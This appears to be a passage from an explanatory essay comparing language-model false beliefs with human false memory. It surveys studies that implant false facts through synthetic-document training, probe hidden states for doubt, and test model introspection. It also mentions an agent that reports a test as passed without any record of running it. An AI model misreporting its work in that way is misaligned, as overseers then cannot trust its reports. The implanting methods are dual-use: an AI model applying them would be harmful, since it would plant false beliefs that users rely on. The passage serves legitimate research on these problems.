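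The warning did not identify the false fact, so the researchers also asked models to name it. After a simpler version of the training, without the web pages, models sometimes named the right topic. But they did so about as often when the researchers said the recent training had been on something true. Evidently the models recalled the topic easily, as a person might recall a recently studied word, but did not recognize it as false. After the full training, models could hardly ever name the topic in a single reply.

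Longer reasoning did not help either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3 32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and tried four ways of making it think longer and more critically, but none consistently reduced its belief in those facts. The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth for egregious facts but towards the falsehood for more plausible ones. In one answer, it recalled the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but did not use it to reject the false temperature, and settled on 450°F.

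These tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model began to repeat itself beyond that point. A more capable model might make better use of longer reasoning. However, across several model families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the false facts were at least as entrenched in larger models as in smaller ones.

Asking for criticism had much more effect on egregious false facts than on more plausible ones. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a passage. The correct knowledge was still in the weights, but the model used it only when the task was to find a mistake. In some cases, models found more errors when the researchers attributed the passage to another model, which resembles the blind spot Tsui measured.

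Search results that contradicted the implanted fact substantially reduced the trained model's belief in it. However, search results supporting the false fact also persuaded the original model, which had not believed it before. Both models seem to have deferred to the text they were shown, so the trained model's change in belief is weak evidence that it recognised a false memory.

### Signs of doubt in hidden states

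A model might assert an implanted fact and still represent it internally as false. Slocum and colleagues first tested for this with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. For most facts, the probe classified the implanted statement as true and the correct one as false. But it gave similar results for the prompted model, which readily abandoned the same claims under pressure, so a probe can classify a statement as true even when the model holds it only weakly.

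The researchers then trained probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained each probe on labeled statements about 59 of the 60 topics, then used it to classify statements about the remaining one. This gave each probe a good chance of finding any general difference between truths and implanted falsehoods.

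The probes missed all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before then. They detected most of the less plausible false facts. The misses are fairly strong evidence that the missed facts carried no general signal of falsehood that a simple classifier could detect, though a more complex classifier might have found one.

The false facts that the probes caught are harder to interpret, because a difference in hidden states does not necessarily mean disbelief. The artificial documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, so training could have linked the false facts with surprise. A probe could detect that link even if the model treated the facts as true. Similarly, a person might remember that a piece of news was astonishing and still believe it.

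Slocum and colleagues examined one such probe by breaking it down into features from a sparse autoencoder. Some features concerned false statements, including conspiracy theories, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal. The researchers included the 20 implanted true facts to stop the probes from simply detecting recent training. Without these true facts, the probes caught more of the false events dated before the training data ended, which suggests the probes were then using traces of the recent training as a shortcut.

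Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for a more direct sign of doubt. They translated hidden states in the middle layers of Qwen3 8B into the ten highest-scoring words and counted how many meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after a model had read a statement in its prompt.

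| Model | Statement | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | The false fact it had learned | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | False facts it had not learned | 0.324 |

Training models on a false fact removed almost all sign that they registered it as false. The same models still reacted to other false statements, although less strongly than the original model did, so the low count for the implanted fact does not mean that training disabled the signal altogether. The measure counts particular words that express doubt and would miss any form of doubt that does not resemble them.

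Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether the count predicted behaviour. They trained a model on documents about roughly a thousand false facts. Each document began with its false fact inside a special tag, so that the model would treat any new fact in the tag as true. They then put false facts in the tag and had a user object twice to what the model said. The model still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, but the count did not predict which facts it would keep asserting (AUROC 0.47).

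A further round of training rewarded the model for using the facts without mentioning the tag. After that, the count did distinguish facts the model always gave up from those it sometimes kept, with an AUROC of 0.79. The signal can therefore correlate with how readily the model gives up a fact, though it may not be the cause.

### Telling real things from invented ones

Implanting one false fact can also affect a model's judgments about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked 25 models, each trained on a different false fact, whether various names were real or fictional. For each name $e$, they compared the probabilities of the two answers:

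$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

The score is the average for 24 real names minus the average for 24 fictional names of the same kinds. A score of 1 means the model separates the two groups completely, and 0 means it gives both the same average. Some of the fictional names were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were newly invented, such as the Ondari River.

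| Model | Separation from famous fiction | Separation from new inventions | Average $p(e)$ for new inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Trained on one false fact | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained on many facts in a tag | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

For models trained on one false fact, separation between real things and new inventions fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The models remained confident that the real things were real, so the whole drop came from believing the inventions more. Separation between real things and famous fiction fell much less, probably because the models had learned that Hogwarts is fictional but could judge the invented Ondari River only by its unfamiliarity. Training on documents that confidently describe nonexistent things may have made the models less likely to treat unfamiliarity as a sign that something is made up.

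The fall may reflect a change in the models' standard for calling something real more than a loss of ability to tell real from invented. If every real name still scored above every invented one, the AUROC would be 1 even though the averages had moved closer together. The change would still matter, because a model that is more confident that an invented river exists is more likely to answer questions about it.

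*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a smaller experiment that found a different kind of damage. Probes on Llama 3 8B scored 40 simple statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true). True statements initially scored 0.88 higher on average than false ones. After training on one of three false facts, this gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78, mostly because true statements scored lower. Training on maths problems also narrowed the gap, to 0.75, but training on ordinary conversations had almost no effect. Some of the damage may therefore come from training on a narrow or unusual subject, whether or not the material is false.

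### Learning from text marked as false

A warning might work better if it appeared in the training data, next to the false claim. Slocum and colleagues tested this by starting every training document with a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also listed which parts were untrue. Both versions weakened belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones.

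The models could understand the notices, since they easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when the researchers showed them the documents and asked. Models also learned the false facts about equally well whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. By contrast, the models in Shih and colleagues' experiment gave much more weight to a confident claim than to a rumour when both were in the prompt. Models can evidently judge a source while reading without applying that judgment to what they learn in training.

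One possible reason is that training rewards a model for predicting the next word. The text after the notice still states the false fact, so learning the fact helps the model predict that text. Training doesn't require the model to store the notice together with the claim.

An instruction to pretend was more effective at preventing belief. In another version of the training, Slocum and colleagues used conversations that began by listing the false facts and telling the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed this instruction, the model no longer asserted the facts. They suggest that it had learned to play a role separate from its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened belief but did not always prevent it.

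People can also remember a claim but forget the warning that came with it. Gallo and colleagues' helper list made weak lures familiar, and participants sometimes forgot that these words came from a list of things they had not studied.

These similar results may have different causes. Gallo and colleagues' participants had understood the warning, and the younger ones used it to reject some of the strong lures. A model trained on labelled documents may never have connected the label to the claim, so it would have no warning to remember.

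## Where the comparison with human memory fails

A person who remembers reading that cakes bake at 450°F can try to recall where they read it. A model that learned the same false temperature from thousands of documents has no memory of reading them, because training kept no record of them in the model. It only adjusted the model's weights slightly after each batch of text, which made the model more likely to produce "450°F".

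### No memory of learning

Someone who thinks "I would remember learning that" is searching their memory for an episode. Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that models have no episodes to search. People's explicit memory holds events and facts, and the hippocampus can store a new event after a single exposure. Implicit memory, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, builds up through repetition and works automatically. Park places language models on the implicit side because they learn gradually, from prediction errors, and spread what they learn over many weights. Park regards hallucination as an expected result of models lacking "episodic metadata about their knowledge".

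This argument is stronger for events than for facts. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering when they learned it, and Park cites patients with hippocampal damage who lost memory for events but kept their general knowledge. A rival theory compares language models to this general knowledge, but Park rejects the comparison because models apply what they know too rigidly. If the comparison is even partly right, a model that answers "Chicago" is much like a person with a mistaken general belief, who can still correct it by recalling "Honolulu".

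The weights may also keep more of a record than Park allows. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another, with random strings in place of the names. The average hidden states for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training. A probe distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy. After further training to report the stage at which it had learned about someone, the model was right about 80% of the time for people left out of that extra training.

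The model kept something closer to a sense of recency than to a memory of an episode. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated an early set at the end, that set moved to the most recent position on the line. Thirty more passes through all six sets mixed together cut the probe's accuracy to about 63%. Slocum and colleagues' models seem to have made little use of such a sense, since after the full training they could almost never name the false topic they had just learned.

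The best reply to Park is that models can keep records elsewhere. A model can still consult text in its context memory, and an agent can save a dated log of what it reads and does. If the log is complete, a missing entry is good evidence that something didn't happen, so an agent that finds no record of running a test should not report that the test passed. But a log covers only what happens after someone turns it on, so it cannot show where the model learned the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

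### No felt delay

A person who takes ten seconds to recall a name has time to notice the struggle, but a standard model takes no longer to produce "Chicago" than "Honolulu".

Reasoning models could treat a long search as a warning, but only if they could detect how long it had taken. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, cannot detect the length of its own reasoning. They also report that models are poor at deciding when to keep working on a problem and when to move on.

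This difference probably matters less than the others. The eyewitnesses' pauses and hedges only modestly predicted their errors, and a model's probabilities already contain much of the information that a delay would provide.

### What a model ought to know

People have an advantage in estimating how much they should remember about their own lives, because anyone who shook hands with Richard Nixon was certainly there at the time. A model can recall a true fact only if the fact appeared in its training text and the model learned it well enough. If $s$ is the probability that the fact appeared and $k$ is the probability that the model can recall it if it did, the probability of recalling a true fact is

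$$r = s \times k$$

Suppose a model has no support for the claim that a famous senator won an Olympic medal. If $s$ is 0.99 and $k$ is 0.9, then $r$ is about 0.89, and the earlier formula for a failed search lowers the probability of the claim from 0.5 to about 0.10. For the same claim about an obscure local councillor, $s$ might be 0.3 and $k$ might be 0.2. The probability falls only to about 0.48, so the model should answer that it doesn't know.

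A model can't search its training text to estimate $s$, and its hidden states seem to contain little information about which passages it has seen. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained probes to detect whether a passage had been in a model's training data. The best AUROC was 0.78 on a test comparing older passages with newer ones, but only about 0.55 and 0.61 on two collections of chat training text.

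*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) examines two families of models whose full training text is public. When a model was given an original passage and an edited version, it assigned the original a higher probability in over 90% of pairs, by a factor of about 1.5 per token. But when a passage appeared more often in one family's training text than in the other's, the extra exposure had only a faint effect. The originals may have received higher probabilities because their wording was more natural.

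Models may not need to remember particular passages to estimate $s$, because general knowledge gives a fair estimate. Anyone who knows how newspapers cover senators can infer that they would have reported a senator's Olympic medal. The probability $k$ is harder to estimate because it depends on the individual model, and models seem to know little about themselves specifically. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. The correlation was 0.28 when the models were asked the same questions about capable AI agents in general.

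The study did not test memory, where models may do better. Fu and colleagues' largest model, for example, was fairly good at judging which questions it could answer. But people predicting whether they will remember something also rely partly on general beliefs about what is memorable, so an estimate can be useful without coming from self-knowledge.

### A probe is not the model's own monitoring

A probe may find a pattern that the model itself never uses. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a probe's answers with the model's own at different points in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model. They showed the model nine numbered sentences, strongly disturbed its hidden states for one of them, and asked which one it was. Early in training, the probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of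 the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

Before training, when the weights were random, the probe was already right 37.2% of the time. A random network does not monitor anything, so a probe can succeed just because a disturbance leaves a trace. A wrong answer from the model does not prove that it lacks the ability, either. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed the same fully trained model at a slightly later layer, its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

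Researchers have borrowed the idea of introspection, or knowing one's own mental states from the inside, to distinguish a model's own monitoring from a trace that others can read. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four criteria for it, which the table applies to a model that says it is unsure where Obama was born.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model is in fact unsure, for instance because its probability is split between two cities |
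| Grounding | The statement depends on that uncertainty and would change if the uncertainty went away |
| Internality | The dependence does not run through text the model has already written, such as "Chicago, or perhaps Honolulu" |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is unsure, and does not merely turn a split probability into hesitant words |

Lindsey tested grounding by injecting concepts into hidden states, but did not demonstrate the last criterion directly.

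Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case that fails this test. After writing a sentence, a model correctly identified its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, but a different model could work out the temperature just as well from the same prompt and sentence.

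A written self-check such as Chain-of-Verification may catch errors, but it is not introspection by these standards, because any reader could compare the same answers.

### The reality check

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that the evidence for introspection in models falls short of two requirements. First, a report should depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Second, it should come from a representation about another internal state, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number grew too large could be accurate without meeting the second requirement.

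Singh and colleagues first re-examined tests in which a model sees examples labelled according to its own hidden states and has to label new ones. One test involved conflicts between weight memory and context memory. For example, a prompt might say that Rome is the capital of France, contradicting the model's knowledge that it is Paris. The model had to predict how strongly each belief was represented inside it, on a three-level scale. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", as represented before the first layer. These classifiers were right 50% to 57% of the time, perhaps because they could detect how common each name was.

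In another test, the labels came from a probe that separated descriptions of ethical and unethical acts. When the researchers scrambled the categories before training the probe, its labels no longer matched the meaning of the text, and the models did little better than they would have by always giving the most common label.

Singh and colleagues also repeated the concept-injection experiment with added trials in which they left the hidden states alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, but they often reported an injection in the added trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever the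 cause.

The researchers leave open the possibility that models can introspect, and they accept that training could probably teach models to tell the two manipulations apart. A general sense that something is wrong could still help catch false recollections, but the result about conflicting beliefs is more worrying. A model that based its confidence on how often a name appears would be confident in its answer about Obama's birthplace, because his name appears very often.

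### Replies to the reality check

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reject the contrast between introspection and detecting something unusual. They consider a model to be introspecting when it detects a change inside itself, as long as its report depends on the change and does more than translate it directly into an answer.

Researchers injected a concept into the hidden state of one of ten words, or of none, and asked three models which word it was. The models named the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing, and correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of unaltered trials. These rates somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept the concepts that each model located best. The models gave few correct answers when the researchers wrote the concept into the text instead, which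 partly answers the objection that models react to anything odd in the prompt.

Zou and colleagues then traced how the models produced these reports. A group of 32 attention heads influenced whether a model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which word it named. When they reset those 32 heads to their normal state, the model tended to answer "none" even though the later heads still carried the location. Similarly, a model could contain a sign that a memory is wrong while another mechanism keeps that sign out of the answer.

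Chat training seems to affect both steps. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, before chat training, claimed to detect an injection about 42% of the time whether or not there was one. The chat version made no false claims but detected only 10.8% of injections at one injection strength. Removing its tendency to refuse raised the detection rate to 63.8%, but it then made false claims in 7.3% of trials without an injection.

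Evidence from outside these injection experiments is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, after training, predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Liu and colleagues cite a more recent study in which GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, was about as good as people at describing how it had weighed factors in a decision.

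### People also infer what they know

Some human metamemory might also fail the reality check. Singh and colleagues define introspection as inspecting one's own mental states and set aside theories in which people infer those states from indirect evidence. In Koriat's account of the feeling of knowing, for example, people judge whether they know an answer by how much comes to mind.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) finds a similar limit in models trained to predict their own accuracy. On questions close to the training examples, the models' confidence tracked whether their answers were correct. On less familiar questions, it predicted whether they would repeat an answer better than whether the answer was correct. The study cites evidence that people's confidence in what they perceive also follows their own consistency more closely than their accuracy. A model that is sure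 of "Chicago" because it always gives that answer is therefore making a kind of mistake that people also make.

Human monitoring can also fail while retrieval continues. Some people with damage to the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes confabulate, meaning they produce false memories without intending to deceive. In 1989 the psychologist Morris Moscovitch described a patient who said he had been married for about four months and had four children, the eldest aged 32. When asked, he explained that they were adopted. He agreed that his account sounded a little strange, but he rejected the true length of his marriage, which was more than 30 years. He evidently had some sense that the story was wrong but did not use it to correct himself.

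Experiments by Armin Schnider and colleagues in the 1990s suggest that patients who confabulate spontaneously can retrieve memories but cannot tell which ones apply now. Patients looked through a series of pictures and indicated which ones had already appeared in that series. A later round used the same pictures, so all of them were familiar and patients had to separate the current round from the earlier one. Those who confabulated spontaneously made many more false alarms in the later round, while other patients with severe memory loss did not.

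Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" for language models, and the word suits certain errors. GPT-4 made up details of a senator's education in support of a wrong answer, much like the man who explained that his children were adopted. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, use the word only for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between attempts, such as DeepSeek's three guesses at a birthday.

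"Confabulation" fits the "Chicago" error less well, because that error comes from a stable association in the weights. An implanted fact such as the 450°F cake is even more stable. "False memory" describes both better, if it means false stored content and not a false experience. "Confabulation" also suggests that a check that once worked has broken. Moscovitch's patient could presumably once reject such a story, whereas a model may never have learned to use the signals it has.
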